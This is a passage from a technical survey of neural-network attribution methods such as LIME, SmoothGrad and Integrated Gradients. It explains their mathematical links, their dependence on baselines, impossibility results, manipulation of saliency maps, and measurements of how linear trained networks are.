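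When σ is large, the coefficient of a superpixel is the mean output over samples that contain it minus the mean output over samples that lack it. Garreau and Mardaoui consider a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If the shape extends over three superpixels, each gets about 1/4, although deleting any one of them from the intact image would change the output to 0. The coefficient is small because three quarters of the samples lack at least one of the other two. But the detector's gradient is zero at almost every image, so a method has to take large steps to find the shape at all.

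Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear fit predicts the model's outputs on LIME's samples, and reporting the result with the explanation. This would directly measure how linear the model is over the chosen neighbourhood.

### SmoothGrad averages gradients around the input

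Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, started from the observation that saliency maps look noisy. They suspected that the gradient itself fluctuates over tiny distances. To check this, they moved an image along a segment so short that its two ends looked identical and the classifier gave the right answer all the way. The derivatives with respect to one pixel nevertheless changed a great deal, even relative to the largest entry of the gradient. They therefore replaced the gradient with an average over n noisy copies of the image:

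SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ), with each εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

The SmoothGrad paper recommends noise with a standard deviation σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little change beyond 50 samples. For x³ at 0, SmoothGrad's expected result is 3σ², which depends only on the noise level. It is 0.03 when σ = 0.1 and 3 when σ = 1.

In high dimensions, nearly all the noisy samples lie in a thin shell around the original image. Inception v3, the network used in *SmoothGrad*, normally takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. With noise at 10% of the range of pixel values, almost every sample is about a tenth as far from the original as an all-black image is from an all-white one. SmoothGrad therefore describes the gradient at that distance, not closer to the image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that Gaussian noise also pushes some pixel values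 out of bounds, so some samples are not valid images, and puts the proportion of the resulting noise in saliency maps at up to 12.6%.

Smilkov and colleagues had no known right answer to compare SmoothGrad against, so they evaluated it by eye. They inspected 200 images and judged the smoothed maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. This suggests that the smoothed maps are easier to read, but they could still describe the network less accurately.

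### When the average slope equals the fitted slope

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that a variant of LIME called C-LIME gives the same explanations in expectation as SmoothGrad if both use the same Gaussian noise. They agree even though C-LIME fits a line to outputs and SmoothGrad averages slopes. C-LIME differs from LIME in that it adds Gaussian noise to continuous features instead of deleting parts of the input, fits an ordinary least-squares line, and drops both the proximity weights and the cap on nonzero weights.

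The proof uses Stein's identity, which takes only a few steps to derive in one dimension. Let x be normal with mean μ, variance σ² and density p.

1. Minimising the mean squared error of a line gives the slope cov(x, f(x))/σ².
2. The average derivative is ∫f′(x)p(x)dx. Integration by parts turns this into [f(x)p(x)] − ∫f(x)p′(x)dx, where the bracket is the difference between the values at the two ends of the range.
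3. The bracket is zero as long as f grows more slowly than the normal density falls.
4. For a normal density, p′(x) = −((x − μ)/σ²)p(x).
5. The average derivative is therefore ∫f(x)((x − μ)/σ²)p(x)dx = cov(x, f(x))/σ², which is the least-squares slope.

For many inputs and outputs, the covariance matrix Σ takes the place of σ²:

average Jacobian = Cov(f(x), x)Σ⁻¹ = least-squares matrix

The function can have kinks, so ReLU networks qualify, but it can't have jumps. For example, a step from −1 to 1 at x = 0 has derivative 0 everywhere except at x = 0, but its least-squares slope under a standard normal distribution is about 0.80.

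Agarwal and colleagues tested the result on small neural networks with up to 15 input features. The two explanations were nearly identical after about 100 samples, far fewer than their theory required. The theorem does not cover the original LIME, which switches words or superpixels on and off instead of adding Gaussian noise.

For other distributions there is an exact correction. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, write it in terms of the score, s(x) = p′(x)/p(x), which measures how fast the logarithm of the density changes. For a normal density the score is −(x − μ)/σ². Let r(x) = s(x) + (x − μ)/σ² be the departure from that. Repeating the derivation with f̃ = f − mean(f), which has the same derivative as f, gives

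least-squares slope − average derivative = mean of f̃(x)r(x) − [f̃(x)p(x)]

Yan and colleagues leave out the bracket because they assume a density that fades to zero fast enough. The uniform distribution on [−1, 1] does not meet this assumption. Its density is 1/2 right up to the edges, so s = 0 inside the interval. The variance is 1/3, so r(x) = 3x, and the mean of x³ · 3x is 0.6. The bracket is 1/2 − (−1/2) = 1. The difference is therefore 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which matches the difference between the slopes of 0.6 and 1 in the table. Without the bracket, the formula would give 0.6, which has the wrong sign.

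The least-squares slope can also exceed the average derivative. For x³ and any distribution with mean 0, the slope minus the average derivative is (mean of x⁴)/(mean of x²) − 3(mean of x²). Under a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which has heavier tails than the normal, the average derivative is still 3 but the slope is 6.

In SmoothGrad the researcher chooses the noise, so the Gaussian assumption holds by construction. Yan and colleagues use Stein's identity to interpret the Jacobian lens, a readout of language models built from averaged Jacobians. The researcher doesn't control how a network's activations vary across a dataset, so how far this interpretation holds depends on how close their distribution is to Gaussian.

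A function also may not be nearly linear even when the two slopes agree. Under the standard normal distribution, the best line for x³ leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, and its slope is 3, while the slope of x³ at the centre is 0.

### Integrated Gradients adds up along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted an explanation that still works under saturation, where the gradient at the input is close to zero. Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a chosen baseline x′ and averages the gradient along the straight line between them. The share of feature i is

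IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The shares add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Let φ(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the output a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the input. By the chain rule, φ′(t) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the i-th partial derivative of f at that point. Integrating each term from 0 to 1 gives that feature's share, so the shares add up to φ(1) − φ(0) = f(x) − f(x′). In practice, one approximates the integral with gradients at 20 to 300 points, though Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. If the approximate shares don't add up to f(x) − f(x′), the calculation probably needs more points.

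With a single feature, completeness means only that the feature's share equals the difference between the two outputs. For the saturated activation in the earlier sigmoid example, Integrated Gradients gives the true change of −0.50 where the gradient gave −0.0027, but running the function twice would give the same number. The method adds information only when it divides a change among several features, and completeness does not determine the division. For example, x² + xy increases by 7 between (1, 2) and (2, 3), and any division that adds up to 7 satisfies completeness. Integrated Gradients assigns 5.5 to x and 1.5 to y, while changing x first and then y would assign 5 and 2, and the opposite order would assign 6 and 1.

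The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal shares to two features with the same role and the same values. Averages over several paths can also do this, but their answers can differ from the straight line's. For min(x, y) between (0, 0) and (1, 3), Integrated Gradients, which uses the straight line, gives x all the credit. Changing the features one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

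Garreau and Mardaoui connect this path average with LIME. They followed Inception v3's prediction along the line from a photograph to a copy in which every superpixel has its mean colour. The prediction did not change at a steady rate, and the gradient could almost vanish where the network's confidence was very high. Because the gradient at either end poorly approximated the gradient along the rest of the path, they averaged the gradients along the line. This made the predicted LIME coefficient of a superpixel equal to the sum of the Integrated Gradients of its pixels.

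They compared this prediction with LIME's actual explanations on 1,000 images per network, using the Jaccard index of the five highest-ranked superpixels (the number in both lists divided by the number in either). For a network with one hidden layer, the index was 0.99. For three deeper networks trained on the same small images, it fell from 0.81 to 0.71 as depth increased. On photographs, where chance would give about 0.05, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for Inception v3. An index of 0.35 corresponds to two or three shared superpixels out of five. The coefficients themselves differed considerably. The path average therefore partly predicts LIME's result in large networks, but a single linear map does not reproduce it. Deeper networks may be less linear between the two images, which would explain the decline with depth, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

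### What a baseline costs

Each share contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a feature that equals its baseline value gets a share of zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that with a black image as the baseline, the explanation for a picture of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no signal, and consider a black image suitable for object recognition. They also mention that an image of pure noise contains no objects, so their advice allows more than one baseline.

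*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test of Integrated Gradients on 500 images with the network ResNet18, scored by DiffID, which measures how well an explanation ranks the pixels that drive the prediction. Changing only the baseline nearly doubled the score, from 0.156 with a black baseline to 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The mean colour scored 0.272.

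Several later methods are meant to reduce this dependence. *FRInGe* (2026) describes methods that average over many baselines, often drawn from the training data. Blur-IG and Guided IG, which *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists among current variants, change the path instead. Averaging makes a result less dependent on any one image, but it still requires choosing a distribution of baselines. The shares then add up to the difference between the output for the input and the average output over that distribution.

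*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that choosing a baseline explicitly can be an advantage, because it makes clear what question the explanation answers. In climate science, for example, one might want to know why a forecast differs from the forecast for an average state. The paper also warns that the average state may never occur, and that the model may be unreliable there.

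A more serious problem is that Integrated Gradients can give the same share for functions that behave differently near the input. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, and compare f(x) = x with g(x) = 3x − 2x². Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so Integrated Gradients gives x a share of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and that of g is −1, so someone who takes the positive share to mean that increasing x will raise the output will be wrong about g.

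*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for all methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's share depends only on its own function. The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the class of possible models includes enough piecewise linear functions, as the class of ReLU networks does. Under these assumptions, using the shares to tell whether the output rises or falls near the input is, in the worst case, no better than random guessing, however small the neighbourhood. The plain gradient does answer this question for small enough steps. Because the theorem covers worst cases, it doesn't show how often Integrated Gradients misleads on trained networks, but the paper's experiments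 on eight datasets also found failures. As an alternative, the paper proposes deciding which changes to the input matter and running the model on them repeatedly.

### Eight methods in one framework

Han and colleagues show that eight explanation methods all fit a linear model g to a network f around an input x. Each method minimises the expected value of a loss ℓ(f, g, x, ξ), where ξ is a random perturbation of the input. The methods differ in the perturbations they use and in whether the loss compares outputs or gradients. If the loss is the squared distance between gradients, the weights of the best g are the average gradient of f, because the mean minimises the average squared distance. For x³ on [−1, 1], comparing outputs gives a slope of 0.6 and comparing gradients gives a slope of 1.

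| Method | Inputs it uses | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | x plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | tx, with t uniform from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | tx, with t close to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | x with random features set to 0, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
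| KernelSHAP | x with random features set to 0, with weights from game theory | Outputs |
| Occlusion | x with one feature at a time set to 0 | Changes in output |

The table uses zero as the baseline. For a linear model w·x, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME recover the weights w, while the other five methods give the products wᵢxᵢ. LIME fits the framework only loosely, because its linear model takes ones and zeros as inputs while the network takes continuous values such as pixels. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true function approximation. On continuous inputs, on-off perturbations can miss a strong dependence. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so changing x from 1 to 0 leaves the output unchanged, although the slope at x = 1 is −π.

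Their no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no fit is good on every neighbourhood, also gives a minimum for the error. A model's worst error is its largest error over all inputs. Let d be the smallest worst error of any model in a chosen class of simple models. If an explanation g from that class is accurate throughout some neighbourhood of x, there is always another neighbourhood in which its error reaches at least d. This is because the error of g is largest at some input x*, where it must be at least d, and the line from x to x* can serve as the second neighbourhood.

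The theorem requires only that the loss be zero exactly when the two models match, and it applies to any kind of network or input. The drawback of this generality is that x* may be far from x. For x³ on [−1, 1] with linear models and absolute error, d is 0.25. The differential at 0 is accurate to within 0.001 for steps up to 0.1. The theorem guarantees only that the differential's error reaches 0.25 somewhere, as it does beyond x = 0.63, so it does not show that an explanation fails at moderate distances.

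The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues ranked the features of a small network that predicts life expectancy, then altered the lowest-ranked ones, which should hardly affect the output. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that a similar reversal occurs even for linear models, where exact explanations exist. Setting feature i to zero lowers w·x by wᵢxᵢ, while adding noise with mean 1/2 changes it on average by wᵢ/2. With weights (2, 1) and input (1, 5), the second feature matters more under deletion and the first matters more under noise. A benchmark that deletes features will therefore tend to favour methods that explain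 deletions, so its ranking is not independent evidence that those methods are better.

### Deciding which changes matter

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that all of them rely on assumptions and asks researchers to report choices such as the baseline, the path and the distribution of perturbations. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement may come from errors or too few samples, but much of it would be expected even if every explanation were correct, because the methods measure different things.

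Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. An applicant who can raise their income by 2% needs to know how the output responds to small increases, and the gradient is a reasonable tool if the model is close to linear over that range. A regulator who asks why this applicant scored lower than a typical one needs a method with a baseline, because the change from a typical application to this one is much larger. An auditor who wants to know how the model responds to income across all customers should fit a line over the customer data. The three slopes may differ in size and even in sign without any being wrong.

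The theorem about differentials does not determine which of these questions to ask, so anyone who wants a linear approximation must first decide which changes matter. In activation patching, the relevant change is the difference between the activations on the two prompts. One can average the gradient along the straight line between those activations, as in Integrated Gradients, or compare the first-order estimate with the measured effect of the full change.

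## Networks built so that the right explanation is known

When a gradient map for a trained network highlights an odd feature, usually nobody knows whether the map is misleading or the network really uses that feature. To find out which, researchers build networks whose rule they already know. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 networks by hand. Each network receives a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds and detects one motif, a particular small arrangement of atoms. They tested each network on molecules that contain its motif and on more than five million that lack it, and found no errors. The right explanation of a positive answer is therefore the set of atoms in the motif.

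Each network had two alternative final steps. In the simplest case, an activation a is 0 without the motif and at least 1 with it. The first final step outputs a, and the second outputs the smaller of a and 1. Both give the same answer for every molecule, but when the motif is present, the first has slope 1 and the second is flat. At exactly a = 1 the second has a kink, where software computes a slope of 0. Each score below is the chance that a random motif atom ranks above a random atom outside the motif, averaged over the 14 motifs, so guessing gives 0.5.

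| Method | First final step | Second final step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |

The gradient is correct in both columns, but in the second it is wrong to infer from the zero gradient that the network ignores the atom. This is an extreme case of saturation. This one case refutes the claim that the inference always works, but it does not show how often the inference fails in trained networks, which Matuszek and colleagues also describe as an open question.

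### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, gave an argument of the same kind that applies to almost any classifier. A classifier computes a logit fᵢ(x) for each class i and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the softmax by exp(g). This factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function. Two classifiers that assign the same probabilities to every input can therefore have very different logit gradients.

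For example, suppose a two-class network with inputs x and y has logits 2x and 0. The gradient of the first logit is (2, 0), and its zero is correct because y has no effect on the probabilities. Adding 50y to both logits changes that gradient to (2, 50), although y still has no effect on the probabilities.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard image network. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image, whatever the class. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

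The reply is to differentiate something that the shift leaves alone. In a difference between two logits, g cancels directly. The gradient of a probability is

∇pᵢ = pᵢ(∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ)

and adding ∇g to every logit gradient changes nothing, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the two extra terms cancel. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that gradients of the training loss are safe from the shift for the same reason, and advise against using logit gradients at all.

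Each alternative has a drawback. In the two-class example at x = 3, the first class has a probability of 0.998, and the gradient of that probability points the right way but has nearly vanished, at (0.005, 0). The logit difference keeps its gradient of (2, 0), but with more than two classes someone has to choose which class to compare against. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants a trigger in a trained network and checks whether explanations find it. In its tests, gradient methods located the trigger better from logits than from probabilities. At a minimum, anyone reporting an explanation should state which output it explains, which is the first item on Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist.

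If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they often look sensible in trained networks. Rearranging the softmax formula gives

∇fᵢ = ∇log pᵢ + ∇log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The first term concerns how the network distinguishes the classes. The second is the same for every class, and g can change it arbitrarily. Srinivas and Fleuret interpret it as the network's implicit estimate of how likely the image itself is. They hypothesize that logit gradients look sensible when this estimate is close to the true distribution of images.

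To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with the implicit estimate pushed towards the true distribution or away from it. They then used each version's gradients to pick the least important pixels for the ordinary network. Gradients from the better-aligned versions identified these pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients. The result fits the hypothesis, but the better-aligned versions also have smoother gradients, and smoothness alone might make gradients better at predicting the effect of deleting pixels.

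### Two functions that nearly agree

Even without the logit shift, two nearly identical loss functions can have very different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret add ε sin(mx) to the loss, which changes its value by at most ε and its slope by up to εm. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 1,000.

A limit on curvature rules this example out. Suppose two functions never differ by more than ε, and the slope of their difference changes at a rate of at most K. If that slope is s at some point, then over a step of length s/K the difference changes by at least s²/(2K). The difference cannot change by more than 2ε, so s is at most 2√(εK). For ε = 0.001 and K = 1, the slopes of the two functions agree to within 0.063. The slope of the sine term can exceed this only because its curvature reaches εm², or a billion.

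The limit assumes that the functions nearly agree everywhere, but tests of a network compare outputs only on realistic inputs. Photographs probably fill a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem of differential geometry to show that a function's derivatives at right angles to a smooth surface of data can be chosen freely without changing its values on that surface. For example, if y is 0 in every input a classifier receives, adding 50y to a logit difference raises its derivative with respect to y by 50 but changes none of the classifier's answers, however smooth the function is. The outputs on the surface determine only the part of the gradient that runs along it.

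For one motif, Matuszek and colleagues built a second hand-set detector, with extra layers that check whether an atom has a neighbour. Every bonded atom has one, so the two detectors agree on real molecules. But Integrated Gradients uses a path of scaled-down inputs that are not molecules, and on those inputs the extra layers affect the result. The method ranked the atoms perfectly on every molecule for the first detector, but on only 7.6% of molecules for the second.

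### Gradient maps that change while the prediction does not

The examples so far compare two networks on one input. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) instead kept the network fixed and changed the input slightly. They took 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, an image network, classified correctly, and randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8 (pixel values normally run from 0 to 255). The predicted class stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and a third method, DeepLIFT. Changes designed to disrupt the maps altered them far more than random noise did.

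They explain the effect by curvature. For a small change δ in the input, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian. For a single unit S = φ(w·x), every entry of the gradient changes by the same relative amount:

(w·δ)φ″/φ′

If an attacker moves each of d inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is √d if w has length 1 and all its entries have the same size. With 10,000 inputs, w·δ is then 100ε, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one.

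This calculation doesn't explain a change in the ranking of the inputs, because all the entries change by the same factor. A new ranking requires at least two units with different weights, whose slopes change by different factors. The factor √d also doesn't explain the effect of random noise, because random signs mostly cancel, so w·δ is typically about ε regardless of the number of inputs. Many ReLU edges close to the image could explain both effects.

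Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose what the new map should look like. They searched for a changed image x′ that minimises

|h(x′) − target|² + γ|f(x′) − f(x)|²

where h is the explanation map, f the network's output and γ the weight given to keeping the output the same. In one case, a picture of a dog received the explanation map of a cat. Across 100 images for each of six explanation methods on the network VGG-16, every predicted class stayed the same, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

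These images lie on a surface where the output is constant, and the gradient is always at right angles to that surface. If the surface bends sharply, the gradient's direction changes a lot over a short distance along it. For example, the function √(x² + y²) equals 0.01 everywhere on a small circle around the origin. At two opposite points of the circle, only 0.02 apart, its gradients point in opposite directions. The differential at one point predicts that a straight step to the other will lower the output by 0.02, but the output is the same at both points.

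To bound the effect, Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth version, the softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

The softplus bends more sharply as β grows, approaching the ReLU, and its second derivative is never more than β/4. If the gradient stays above some minimum length, its direction provably changes by at most βCd between two points on a surface of constant output, where d is the distance along the surface and C depends on the weights.

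This suggests a defence: compute the map with a small β while leaving the network's predictions unchanged. With β near 1, the maps for the manipulated images returned approximately to the originals. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 times as many runs. The stability comes from differentiating a different function. At β = 1 the softplus differs from the ReLU by up to 0.69 at every unit, so the smoothed map describes broader trends around the image rather than the original network's differential.

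These results are consistent with the theorem about differentials. Ghorbani and colleagues say explicitly that the gradient correctly measures the response to infinitesimal changes at both the original and the altered image. But anyone who uses the map to describe how the network responds to that kind of picture assumes that the gradient stays roughly the same over changes too small to see, and in these networks it often did not.

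### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used this idea to test saliency maps in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

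The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. It works like ordinary backpropagation, except that it sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, so its result is not the network's differential.

For Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, randomising only the top layers reduced the rank correlation between old and new scores to about zero. But ignoring the signs of the scores, the maps remained similar, and a bird was still recognisable in them after several blocks of the network had random weights. This is probably because both methods multiply by pixel values, which contain the bird's outline regardless of the network's weights.

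Passing is only weak evidence for a method, since a method's maps can depend on the weights and still mislead. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also disputes what failing means, arguing that the outcome depends on the images. When an image shows a single object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight the object, which makes it hard to tell a trained network from a random one. The paper therefore uses images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the correct object for each network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The plain gradient also passed, so this version of the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

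*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still cites the original result as one reason that attribution methods, though useful for triage and debugging, are not sufficient for explaining internal computation.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also relies on building two models with the same explanation. It applies to both Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which divides the output among features by a rule from game theory. It covers whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, and also whether the output responds to a feature at all, for instance to a watermark on an X-ray.

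For any behaviour near the input x, such as rising, and any number s, the proof constructs a model with that behaviour and a share of s for the feature in question.

1. Take a model that depends on this feature alone. Linearity reduces the problem to a function of one variable.
2. Completeness then fixes the share at f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline.
3. Part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of x. Bend f there until the average equals f(x) − s.

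The same steps produce a falling model with the same share. Someone who sees only the share must give the same answer for both models, or the same odds of each answer. Their probabilities of being right about the rising model and about the falling one therefore add up to at most 1, the same total as for a coin toss.

The models in the proof need only two linear pieces outside the neighbourhood, although *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as one about complex functions with many linear pieces. Bilodeau and colleagues also study the simple family *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of the share disagrees with the sign of the slope at *x* = 1 in more than a quarter of cases.

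The exception for the plain gradient holds only if the class of models is limited further. The proposition gives a single distance δ within which the gradient can detect a response to a feature, for a whole class of differentiable models. But the functions 0 and kt² have the same gradient at t = 0, and over any fixed distance kt² can change by any amount if k is large enough. If the curvature is at most K, the gradient can distinguish models that change by at most εδ/2 within distance δ from models that change by more than εδ, as long as δ is at most ε/(2K).

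Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of the eight datasets and found the right answers by changing one input feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and running the networks on the altered inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the three image datasets. The gradient's theoretical advantage therefore did not carry over to changes of this size in image networks, although the experiments tested only ten pixels per image and a single pixel may have very little effect.

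### Planting a feature in the training data

Other researchers plant a known feature in the data and let the network learn from it. This gives more realistic networks than setting weights by hand, but it makes the right explanation less certain. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), for example, generates tables with 20 features. In one table, 15 are pure noise, and a formula gives the true importance of the other five. But the formula describes the rule that produced the labels, and the network being explained may have learned a different rule. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises several earlier benchmarks for defining the right answer independently of the model in this way.

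Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, planted a faint watermark in photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set it appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In a second it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. The networks trained on the first set did use the watermark, because their score for telling cats from dogs (again on a scale where 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer predicted the label.

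The explanations barely reflected this difference. Across five methods, including Integrated Gradients, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance whenever a watermark was present. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether it had been informative or evenly spread in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, also highlighted the watermark.

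Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is. That is a serious problem for anyone using the maps to check whether a network relies on a shortcut, but it does not show that the maps were wrong about the networks. A network trained on evenly spread watermarks may have to detect the mark to discount it. Even networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the test images carried one, so their outputs responded to it too.

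The experiment did not include the plain gradient, which lacks the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ that produces part of the effect in Integrated Gradients. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding so that bright pixels had low numbers, the pictures looked exactly the same, but Integrated Gradients gave the watermarked area less importance than before in the networks trained with watermarks.

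## Measurements of how linear trained networks are

Researchers use three main methods to measure how far from a point a trained network's differential stays accurate. They compute the distance to the nearest edge of a linear region, compare the first-order estimate with the true change as the step grows, or compare the Jacobians at two nearby points.

These measurements can give conflicting results for the same function. For example, suppose the slope of a function of one variable switches between 0.99 and 1.01 every 0.001. The nearest edge is always within 0.0005, so the function looks far from linear by that measure, yet the first-order estimate for a step of length 1 is only 1% off. If the slope switches between 0 and 2 instead, the edges are in the same places and the graph stays within 0.0005 of a straight line of slope 1, but the differential gives a change of 0 or 2 for a step of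 length 1, when the true change is 1.

A short distance to the edge therefore doesn't imply a large error beyond it. Someone who wants to predict the effect of a change needs to know the error of the first-order estimate, but each test of that error covers only the directions and lengths the researcher tried. A Jacobian covers all directions at once. If it changes by no more than δ anywhere along a step h, the error is at most δ|h|. A large change in the Jacobian doesn't necessarily mean a large error, because the change may concern directions other than that of the step, or cancel out along the step.

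### Linear regions in ReLU networks

Lee and colleagues computed the distance from each of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits to the nearest edge of its linear region, in a four-layer ReLU network that classified 98% of them correctly. The median distance was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091. No two images shared a region. They also measured distance as the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, which equals the smallest change to a single pixel that reaches an edge. The median was then 0.0053. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is between one and two of the 255 steps from black to white.

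Training can enlarge the regions. Lee and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalizes small |z| and steep gradients of z, the two quantities that determine the distance to an edge. The median distance rose to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy, and to 0.030 in a network whose accuracy was one percentage point lower. In that network, some regions were large enough to contain images of both a 1 and a 7 that looked alike.

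The gain was much smaller in an 18-layer network for photographs. Computing the distances would have taken too long, so Lee and colleagues compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at copies whose pixel values had been changed by up to 8/256. The penalty reduced the median change in the gradient by only 6%. They also searched for the copies whose gradients differed most from the original image's. In the ordinary network, only 42 of 1,024 such copies received a new label, so the gradient was often unstable even where the predicted label stayed the same.

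In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that, for random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of units. This is far slower than the exponential growth that specially constructed networks can reach, and their experiments suggested that training does not change the number of regions much. They also found that the average distance to the nearest region boundary shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of units. By this measure a larger network looks less linear, even if each of its units contributes less to the output.

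Crossing from one linear region to the next can change a network's Jacobian very little. In *Local linearity analysis of deep learning CT denoising algorithms*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave an image of a lung with a round lesion to a ReLU network that removes noise from CT scans. They raised the lesion's contrast from 0.007 to 0.04 per millimetre in tiny increments, and the input passed through 33,992 linear regions. On average, it entered a new region each time the contrast rose by about one part in 7,000 of its original value. But each crossing switched at most one ReLU, and the Jacobians on either side were nearly the same.

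Li and colleagues then set a limit on the percentage error and looked for the fewest images whose Jacobians could approximate the network within that limit. Four were enough for contrasts from 0.001 to 0.08 across a range of background intensities. The number depends on the chosen limit. A network that removes noise may also be closer to linear than a classifier, because it returns an image much like its input. The approximation was less reliable for noise than for contrast. At one of two background intensities, it predicted roughly how much noise would remain but not where in the image.

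### Gradients that resemble noise

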